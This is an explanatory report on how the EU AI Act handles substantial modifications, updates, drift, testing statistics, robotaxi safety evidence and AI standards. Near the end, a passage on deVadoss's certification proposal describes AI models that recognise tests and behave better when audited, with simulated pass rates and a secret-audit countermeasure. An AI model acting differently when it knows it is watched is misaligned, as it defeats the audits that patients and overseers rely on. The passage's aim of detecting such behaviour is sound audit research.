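The AI Act's test does not apply directly to machinery, which is now in Section B, and Article 43 is not among the articles that the Commission must reflect in machinery law. The maker of a robot arm therefore uses the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification, which suits mechanical parts better than software. An increased risk counts only if it requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If an unplanned update makes the arm's person detector less reliable, and the remedy is a better model rather than a fence or a light barrier, the update may not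 be a substantial modification.

A robot with a network connection also has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, and the same update can pass one law's test but fail the other's. For example, a new remote maintenance function might give attackers a way in without changing how the robot moves.

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. The guidelines on substantial modification were still pending in June, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December.

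CERRE suggests that the guidelines include criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance, numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and don't count. EU guidance on device software already has examples of both kinds of change and a flowchart. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, it matters whether an update opens new routes for attack or makes a known attack more likely. CERRE also wants the guidelines to cover changes outside the model, such as a new filter on its outputs or a different arrangement for human oversight. A hospital that stops asking a doctor to confirm each result may change the risk to patients more than a retrained model would.

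CERRE recommends that routine updates should not normally require a new assessment, so that makers are not afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to its series of papers, and they would benefit from this approach. The concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, since some device makers already leave models unchanged to avoid the cost of reassessment.

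### Planned updates and open-ended learning

Planned retraining fits the AI Act's test well. Suppose the maker of the tumour-marking software intends to retrain its model every three months on scans from more hospitals. It includes a plan like those the FDA approves in its technical documentation, and the notified body examines the plan as part of its assessment. A version that stays within this plan needs no new assessment under the AI Act, though device law may still require the notified body's approval. If the maker instead adds a function that detects a collapsed lung, it changes the intended purpose, and the exemption for retraining does not cover that change.

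Smaller adjustments are harder to classify. In CERRE's example, a company uses software to rank job applicants and lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the risks. Similarly, a hospital could raise the score at which its software marks a tumour. A careful maker would have the range of permitted settings assessed in advance.

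Even a well-planned update to one product can make another perform worse. CERRE imagines a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and system C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A's vendor then recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Because a "high-risk" score now describes a different group of patients, B and C may receive inputs outside the range on which their makers tested them. C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Under the Act's test, which applies to each system separately, none of the three has undergone a substantial modification.

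Testing an update on users may also require a new assessment. Software companies often send a new version to a random group of users and compare the results with those of the old version. According to CERRE, an authority could treat this as research on a future product or as the use of a modified one, and in the second case it could require a new assessment. Article 60 allows testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, with a test plan, supervision by authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. The European Union's 2026 amendment extended this option to Section A products.

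The exemption mentions systems that learn, but open-ended learning fits its test poorly. Suppose the retinal software in an eye clinic learns from every diagnosis a doctor corrects. Its maker cannot describe the model that will exist in two years, because that depends on future patients. The maker can describe only limits on the learning, like those in machinery law, and the notified body can assess these. But if the maker cannot say where the learning might lead, it has not determined the changes in advance in any useful sense. The exemption is therefore easiest to apply to systems whose learning is most limited.

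*AI agents*, which plan a task and carry it out in several steps using other software, raise this problem even when their underlying model is locked. An agent can remember earlier tasks and adjust its plans in response to results, so its behaviour may change. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write that distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification is one of the main difficulties for companies that sell agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour changes.

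This conclusion does not rule out agents in general. A maker could trace at least some of the changes by keeping dated copies of an agent's memory, limiting the tools it may use and repeating a fixed set of tests each week. Nannini and colleagues advise companies to start with a complete inventory of what the agent does to the outside world, including the systems it connects to, the data it moves and the people it affects. For a hospital agent, the list might include reading records, ordering tests and sending messages to patients. A later version that could also change prescriptions would then clearly be a different product. The paper analyses legal texts and relies partly on draft standards that may change. It reports that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes during use.

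### Changes made by suppliers and users

The software that sorts emergency patients by urgency relies on a *general-purpose AI model*, which can perform many different tasks. If the supplier replaces that model, the software changes too. The Act's test then depends on what the software's maker foresaw. CERRE considers a similar case, in which a vendor puts a newer general-purpose model into its recruitment software and accuracy changes significantly. It concludes that the need for a new assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated such a replacement.

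The maker could plan for new models by setting tests that each must pass before it sorts real patients. Stating in the plan only that the supplier may release new versions would be much weaker, since the notified body would have no evidence of how those versions will sort patients. If the supplier switches models without notice, the maker may be selling a substantially modified product without knowing it.

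In general, anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. It would be odd to apply this rule to a supplier that updated its model for thousands of customers and does not know about the emergency software. The software's maker most likely remains responsible, so the maker has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

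The European Union's 2026 amendment helps the maker negotiate that contract, because it adds AI models by name to the supplies for which Article 25(4) requires a written agreement. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the models under an open-source licence.

If a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to share documentation and known failures and to give access for testing, unless it has clearly prohibited that use. Article 25(4) contains no such exception, and CERRE finds it unclear which rule prevails when a supplier has prohibited high-risk uses but its system becomes a component of a high-risk system.

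A hospital also becomes a provider if its engineers retrain the emergency software on local records and the change is substantial. It then takes over the maker's duties for that version. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require the hospital to tell the original maker about the change. The maker might then keep sending updates to a system that no longer resembles the one it tested.

### Drift in an unchanged model

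Locked tumour-marking software may miss more tumours when a new scanner supplies the images. The scanner changes the images but not the software, and the definition of a substantial modification starts with "a change to an AI system". On the most natural reading, drift in the inputs alone never triggers a new assessment, however much performance falls.

If the provider's instructions list three scanner models and a hospital connects a fourth, that looks more like incorrect use of the software than a modification. One could argue that the new scanner changes the intended purpose, because under the Act this includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies, and the hospital is using the software outside those conditions. But that argument doesn't apply if the scanner is the same and the patients have changed.

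If the maker learns that its product is no longer as accurate as the Act requires, it must still correct the product, but someone has to notice the drift first.

Fixing the fault may also take more paperwork than leaving it. A maker that retrains the model to suit the new scanner may need a new assessment if it did not plan for the change, whereas doing nothing breaks the law but does not prompt an assessment. A maker can avoid this problem by including retraining for drift in its original plan, with a measured fall in performance as the trigger.

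### Older designs under Article 111(2)

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the duties begin, until their designs change significantly. After such a change, the provider must meet all the duties, including the conformity assessment.

The AI Act does not define a "significant change in design", but recital 177 of the original text treats it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That equivalence makes sense for a new function or a different model architecture, but it is hard to apply to routine retraining. This is because whether a modification is substantial depends partly on what the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, and an older system has never had one under the Act.

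Suppose a company first sells its retinal software in May 2028 and retrains it in March 2029, and that it described the retraining in the device-law file its notified body examined. If that description counts as planning the change, the company can keep retraining for years without meeting the AI Act's rules on training data. If it does not, an ordinary update could make the company subject to all of the Act's duties at once. The first reading is better for patients who would benefit from an improved model, while the second prevents a company from using an old approval to avoid the Act indefinitely. The Commission's guidelines could settle which reading applies.

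### Is it still the same system?

The legal test resembles the philosophical puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act implicitly has to answer this question for AI. The first conformity assessment describes the system, monitoring checks that the description still holds, and a substantial modification is the point at which the law treats the system as new.

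Ferrario proposes to identify an AI system by its function, such as sorting patients, its *trustworthiness profile* and its *trustworthiness level*. The profile lists the requirements the system must meet to work properly, covering matters like accuracy, fairness and explanations. The level measures how well the system meets them at a given time. Under this proposal, if any of the three changes, it is no longer the same system.

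Ferrario tests the idea on hospital software that gives emergency patients high or low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease affects mainly older people, and the maker retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, so a regulator who looked only at accuracy would miss the effect of these changes. The maker insists that nothing important has changed, but many doctors disagree because the explanations have become useless in conversations with families. By Ferrario's criteria, the software has become a new system because its list of requirements is different, unless the maker determined these changes in advance.

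The proposal's weakness is measurement. Taken literally, the rule that the level must stay the same would make a system new after even a slight improvement, so a regulator would need to decide how much variation to allow. Combining many requirements into one figure can also hide a decline in one if another improves. Ferrario presents his work as a conceptual aid, not a tested procedure.

His second argument is about copies of a system in use at the same time. He finds that the Act has no clear test of its own for when two versions count as the same system. This matters for software that learns in use, because copies in 200 clinics may all behave differently after a year. If one of them harms a patient, the authority has to decide whether the evidence applies to the other 199. Ferrario recommends that makers state the intended purpose precisely enough to test, and report performance in a standard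 form so others can compare versions.

A change that the law permits can still mislead the people who use the product. Suppose a radiologist has learned over two years that her tumour-marking software often misses small tumours near the heart, so she checks that area herself. A planned update corrects this weakness but makes the software less reliable near the ribs. She may keep checking near the heart instead of near the ribs for months before she finds out.

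In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the term "update opacity" for cases where an expert user cannot tell why the new version of a model gives a different answer from the old one for the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant information. Sometimes it is in a technical file that no doctor has time to read, or in a form that doctors cannot use. They argue that the AI Act helps to decide which changes matter to regulators but is too coarse to decide what each user needs to know about a permitted change.

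Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for reporting changes. The maker would track performance against the original requirements, tell users about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system, and escalate changes that exceed the permitted limits. If users were told about every change, they would soon stop reading the notices. Different people would also get different information. For example, the radiologist might see a short note about tumours near the ribs, while the hospital's engineers received the full test results. Ferrario and Hatherley also discuss restricting updates so that the model keeps behaving as before where users depend on it. That protects the radiologist's habits but may rule out some improvements.

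The paper leaves open who should set the thresholds. A maker has a reason to set them high, because a notice that its product has become worse at something is bad for sales.

### Small losses that add up

An update can also pass every test and still contribute to a serious decline. Suppose a plan allows each version of a model to be up to 2 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, perhaps to allow for chance variation in the tests. The original is 90% accurate. Each of the next five updates is 1.5 points less accurate than the version before it, so all five pass. The fifth update is 82.5% accurate and makes 175 mistakes per 1,000 cases, compared with 100 for the original.

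Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials. A company can get a new drug approved by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug that works much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) applied the idea to medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. They studied rules that automatically approve or reject each proposed update based on its test results. In their simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under simple rules that did not control the rate of mistaken approvals over the whole series of updates.

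Frequent updates also make it more likely that an inaccurate one will pass by chance. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an update that is too inaccurate. If a maker proposes 20 such updates and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. A rule that seems strict for a single update can therefore be lenient for a product that changes every month.

Feng, Emerson and Simon designed two approval rules that limit mistaken approvals across a series of updates. Under both rules, the tests draw on a shared allowance for error and compare each update with earlier approved versions as well as the latest one. In simulations, both rules controlled bio-creep without greatly reducing the number of useful updates approved.

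The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor, as the FDA already recommends. In the example above, the first update would still pass because it is 1.5 points below the original, but the second would fail because it is 3 points below.

For this comparison, Feng, Emerson and Simon assumed that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, which is rarely true of a hospital over several years. If drift has reduced the original model's accuracy to 80% on today's patients, a new version with 82.5% will look like an improvement, even though it is less accurate than the original was when new. A plan could also require every version to meet a fixed minimum accuracy.

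The AI Act has no explicit rule on losses that build up over several updates. If the initial assessment accepted a plan with a 2-point allowance for each version, the maker foresaw all five updates, so arguably none of them is a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic review of whether small updates have together become substantial, though it warns that this would add to companies' work. Until such a review exists, the notified body can best prevent bio-creep at the first assessment, by refusing a plan that compares each version only with the one before.

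## What can testing before sale show, and what can it not?

The notified body must judge a maker's plan before the product is in general use, from evidence the maker can gather in advance. That evidence may concern the maker's documents and procedures, the product's performance on a set of test cases, or its behaviour in all the conditions where people will use it. Patients and workers depend on its behaviour in use, but an assessor can directly examine only documents and test results.

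### Documents, test results and behaviour in use

Documents are the easiest thing to check. An assessor can read the technical file for retinal software, interview staff, and confirm that the company records where its images came from and has someone in charge of risk. If the assessor is competent, this is evidence of how the company works. A company with good records is probably more likely to find its own mistakes, but an assessor could approve every procedure without learning how many patients the software misdiagnoses.

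To measure the accuracy of diagnostic software before sale, somebody has to run it on patients whose condition specialists have already established. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor, was tested on 900 people at ten primary-care sites. It found 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity), *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports. The studies of a later product, AEYE-DS, had preset minimum targets of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The results were 92–93% and 89–94%, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports.

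Such figures hold for patients like those in the trial, for the same kind of camera, and for one definition of the right answer. Changing that definition can change the figures a great deal. Researchers compared a later version of IDx-DR with the judgement of three specialists in routine Dutch care. The same software found 91% of the cases that needed referral under a European grading standard, but only 68% under an international one (*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*).

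No test can cover every condition of use, so a claim about all of them also needs an argument that the test cases represent future cases. RAND, an American research organisation, made this point in testimony about a road test for autonomous cars, which could show basic driving skills but not how safe the car is. A short test works tolerably well for people because an examiner can assume that someone who recognises a cyclist in the morning will also recognise one in the evening, but the examiner cannot assume this of a trained model.

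### How many tests would rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a product passes every test. It could still have a failure rate *p* that is too low to show up in the sample. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor can reject any rate that would make such a clean record very unlikely, say less than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

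(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but cannot claim a much lower rate with the same confidence.

A perfect test score can be weak evidence when few of the people tested have the disease. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested a program called DAIRET on photographs from 1,051 people with diabetes. Only 25 of them had disease serious enough for referral, and the program flagged all 25. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity had a lower bound of 86.3%, so the program could miss about one such patient in seven. None of the 1,051 had severe disease, so the study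 provides no direct evidence about severe cases.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

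Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for more demanding claims.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it is about as safe as human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

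The last row allows for a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show that their death rate was lower.

By the rule of three, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its driverless shuttles meet the EU's suggested limit of one death in ten million hours. With 1,000 shuttles running ten hours a day, that would take more than eight years.

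### What robotaxi fleets have shown since

The self-driving car company Waymo has now driven nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, with 271.3 million miles logged without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove most of them while carrying paying passengers, so most of this evidence came after release. People have also died in crashes during those miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

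The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, supports the same conclusion. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

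Together, these figures are good evidence that Waymo's service has injured fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same cities. They are weaker evidence about any one version of its software, because Waymo combines data from all its releases to have enough. Its comparison also excludes freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow.

How safe a self-driving car appears also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas the new UN regulation refers to a "competent and careful" driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for them. Instead, it uses a model of an attentive driver in its own testing.

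There is little comparable evidence for other companies. They do not publish their driverless mileage in the United States, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), compares types of crash instead, which requires no mileage data but cannot show how often crashes happen. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but the Chinese government releases no public crash data, according to Understanding AI.

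### How changes after certification weaken the evidence

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the test conditions match the conditions of use, the outcome of one trial does not affect the outcome of another, and the system stays the same. Every kind of change after certification breaks at least one of these assumptions.

Drift means that the conditions of use no longer match those of the test. If tumour-marking software makes no errors on 300 images from a hospital's scanner, that result sets an upper limit on its failure rate with that scanner. The limit no longer applies once the hospital replaces the scanner.

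An update changes the software that the maker tested, so strictly speaking *n* goes back to zero. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles through the end of March, so it drove about 17 million miles a month over the next three months. If a fleet of that size received a new model every month, a month without a death would show only that the latest model causes fewer than about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate. Starting from zero is probably too strict, since a new version usually has much in common with the old one. But the maker has to justify how much of the old evidence still counts, and the formula doesn't determine that.

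A supplier's change has the same effect. If the supplier replaces the language model behind the emergency-queue software, the software's maker could unknowingly keep citing test results for the old model.

An adaptive system changes, and what it does in one case may depend on what it learned from earlier ones, so testers cannot assume that the system is fixed or that trials are independent. Copies of the system also become different from one another, so a thousand trials spread over 100 robot arms may amount to only ten trials of each arm.

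Trials may not be independent even if nothing changes. A thousand photographs of the same 50 patients provide much less evidence than photographs of a thousand patients. Cars that share software or a central service can also fail together. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have resulted.

### Do test results carry over to new hospitals?

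Medical researchers can check directly whether test conditions match use by testing a finished model at hospitals that did not supply its training data. This is called *external validation*. One well-studied model, from the software company Epic, warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers measured its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

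Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three external studies with a total of 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that variation may come from differences in how researchers defined sepsis rather than from the model's weaknesses.

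Epic's second version did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance varied widely between institutions, and many alerts were false. The study sensibly recommends that each hospital validate the model locally, which means a buyer cannot rely on even good results from elsewhere.

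An overall score can also hide a drop in performance where it matters most. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a model for detecting pancreatic cancer that scored AUCs of 0.997 and 0.999 on two sets of test cases from Taiwan. In a separate group of US patients, the AUC was still high, at 0.920, but the share of tumours smaller than 2 cm that the model detected fell from 92.1% to 63.1%. Surgeons have the best chance of removing tumours when they are small.

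Poor images can also cause problems. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) points out that retinal programs with high sensitivity in controlled settings must handle missing or low-quality photographs in everyday screening.

How much a validation study can show depends on where its test cases come from. The table is adapted from a list in *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*.

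| Source of the test cases | What they can test |
|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random from the training hospitals | New patients from a familiar mix |
| A hospital left out of training | Different scanners and patients |
| A later period | Changes in medical practice |
| Another region or country | Transfer to new institutions |
| New patients during normal care | Also the effects of workflow, how common the disease is, and how staff respond |

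A test can include many hospitals and still be undemanding. If the maker pools data from 20 hospitals and splits them at random into training and test sets, the model is tested on hospitals that also supplied training data. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* points out that a study of new patients can have the same weakness if it takes place where the developers built the model. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, recommends reporting results for each site separately. An assessor who saw only the average could miss a hospital where the software hardly works. Studies before sale also can't include scanners that come onto the market later.

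### What can reduce the uncertainty?

The simplest way to make a test more informative is to restrict the product to the conditions tested. If a company sells retinal software for one camera only, it needs no evidence about other cameras. But the restriction can fail. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101. The car stopped in the right-hand lane of a stretch with no shoulder. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. A maker therefore also has to test what its system does after it leaves the permitted area by mistake.

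Another method is to put a simpler safeguard between the model and the machine. A light curtain can stop a robot arm whatever the vision model outputs, and a fixed limit can prevent ventilator software from setting a dangerous pressure. Engineers can test these safeguards by traditional methods. If a safeguard works independently of the model, its test results remain valid when the maker retrains the model or the model keeps learning.

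Engineers may even be able to prove formally that a small component like this has a particular property, for example that a speed limiter never lets the arm exceed 250 millimetres per second while a sensor reports a person nearby. The proof would cover every possible input to the limiter, so the rule of three would not apply. But it would not show that the sensor detects every person, because nobody can specify exactly which combinations of pixels show a person.

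Both fixed limits and proofs require someone to define the dangerous outputs in advance. No simple limit can detect a tumour in a scan marked as clear. In traffic, even stopping can be the wrong response. In 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. In November 2025, a Waymo robotaxi ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, and it stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. A rule that a car must not move after a collision would have helped the woman but not the teenager.

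Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would not repeat the mistakes that caused those deaths, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because none of those mistakes occur in crashes between human drivers.

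A safety case, like the one the new UN regulation requires for robotaxis, can combine these kinds of evidence. In one for the tumour-marking software, the maker would have to argue openly that its test scans represent the hospitals that will buy the software.

A safety case can also help with updates. Waymo evaluates each new release against acceptance criteria, and later uses crash data from the road to check whether its method works. Several years of good results support this method of approving releases, even if they provide little direct evidence about the newest one. But the company sets the criteria itself, and a safety case cannot cover a hazard that neither the company nor the assessor has thought of.

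### A certificate with a failure rate and an expiry date

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) proposes writing the limits of testing into the certificate. An assessor would certify that a fixed version of a system fails less often than a stated rate, in a stated mix of conditions and at a stated level of confidence, instead of certifying that the system conforms. The certificate would be valid until a stated expiry point. If the software changed, monitoring raised an alarm or the certificate expired, the user would have to switch to a fallback, such as a human specialist.

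In the paper's main example, the system must fail in fewer than 5% of cases. The assessor examines 400 cases and certifies the system, at 97.5% confidence, if it fails in no more than 11. DeVadoss argues that the AI Act has no equivalent, since it does not specify how confident anyone must be in a claim of conformity or how long the claim holds. The point about confidence is fair, but the one about time goes too far. Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate for AI in a product lasts at most five years, although a declaration by a maker that assesses its own product has no such limit.

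A company would have reasons to manipulate this kind of claim, and much of the paper is about preventing that. A company could, for instance, declare an easier mix of cases than its customers have. In the paper's simulations, this raised from 0.2% to 46% the chance that a system with too high a failure rate would pass. DeVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix with records of actual use and charging the company a penalty for the difference.

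Some current AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. DeVadoss therefore wants auditors to decide secretly, before use begins, which real cases they will examine afterwards. In DeVadoss's example, a system fails in 6% of real cases but has 60% fewer failures whenever it recognises a test. It would pass an ordinary audit 74% of the time, but a secret one only 0.2% of the time. But a secret audit needs real cases, so it cannot take place before the product is in use.

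The proposal also shows that protecting small groups requires many more test cases. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare condition, and the software fails for 15% of them, three times the permitted rate. An audit of 400 random cases would include about four of these patients and would certify the software 85% of the time. A reliable guarantee for the group would require about 31,200 cases.

Frequent updates are harder still, because deVadoss would treat any change to the certified configuration as a substantial modification. The paper simulates series of 24 consecutive certifications. When the assessor made each test stricter to reduce the risk of ever certifying a bad version, only 21% of acceptable versions passed. When the assessor repeated the same test each time, 94% passed, but 23% of the series included at least one mistaken certificate. A third rule, which limits the share of certificates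 that are wrong, passed 92% of acceptable versions, but 34% of the series included at least one mistaken certificate. DeVadoss leaves the choice between these risks to regulators.

These results all come from calculations and simulations, and nobody has tried the scheme on a real AI product. It would need independent experts to judge the outcomes, and access to records of use that companies may not want to share. It also works better for common errors than for rare disasters. An assessor can check a 5% limit with 400 cases, but checking a limit of one failure in a million uses would take three million trials without a failure. If the product changes every month, the maker would usually have replaced the software before anyone could finish the test.

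## Who checks conformity, against what standards, and how well?

Tests before sale help only if someone competent examines the results, and for many AI systems that person works for the maker. Companies that sell high-risk AI for recruitment or credit scoring check their own quality system and technical file, then sign the declaration of conformity. Of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, which is an independent assessor.

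For AI in products, the sectoral law determines who checks conformity. The maker of retinal software always needs a notified body. Under toy law, the maker of a ride-on car that brakes for obstacles can go without one if it follows harmonised standards, but these must also cover Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The toy maker therefore has this option only if the AI standards exist.

### The state of the AI standards

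Most of the standards meant to support the AI Act do not exist yet. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to adopt them, a deadline later extended to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. They published the first in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, written for all sectors. Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks digital regulation. It appears to be the only AI Act standard cited there by early December.

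The table lists the drafts from Nannini and colleagues and adds later stages from *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), an update by Danish Standards, Denmark's standards body.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
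| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in January 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Consultation expected in September 2026 |

iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, 21 months after the first deadline.

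Article 17 is not among Articles 8 to 15, so the one cited standard does not help the toy maker avoid a notified body. If the duties began today, the toy maker would need one. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE predicted this problem in its April 2026 *Q&A*, arguing that gaps in the standards would push makers who normally certify their own products into paying for outside assessment. The European Union's July amendment kept the condition about standards. It also provides that high-risk status alone does not require a notified body. A toy maker could cite that rule as an exemption, but this reading would leave the condition with almost no effect.

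CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets a draft skip the final vote if national members support it at the consultation stage. Any comments are then left for the next edition. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts. A gap that an expert finds during the consultation may therefore remain in the published standard.

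The European Commission can still refuse to cite a weak standard. According to its *General FAQ*, it checks whether a standard accurately reflects the AI Act before citing it. DIGITALEUROPE says the Commission has already signalled that many of the general AI standards will not pass. If so, makers could use them as guidance but would get no presumption of conformity.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge the draft standards because the drafts are confidential until the consultation. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

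### Do the standards set a pass mark?

EN 18286 is a standard for processes. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, welcomes it for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An assessor can use it to check that a company tests each new version of its retinal software and records the results, but it does not set a minimum share of diseased eyes that the software must detect.

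The later standards may go further. The cybersecurity draft is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure deals adequately with a weakness. But a standard for every sector can hardly set one accuracy figure for both retinal software and toy cars, so such figures would have to come from standards for particular products. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with the AI Act and product law together. These are supposed to build on the cited standards for both laws, so most will have to wait until the general AI standards are finished.

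AI agents are another likely gap in the standards. Nannini and colleagues expect the risk management standard to require makers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. But much of the research on attacks against agents appeared too late for the draft cybersecurity standard they examined. They cite a report by the policy organisation The Future Society, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

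The retinal software company must meet the AI Act's requirements even if the standards are missing, so its notified body will have to decide what evidence is enough. Without shared standards, two bodies could reasonably ask for different evidence.

### What a notified body examines

If the retinal software company applies to a notified body, the body audits its quality management system by visiting the company, interviewing staff and tracing some decisions through the records. It also examines technical files, but only a sample of them for most devices in the middle risk classes.

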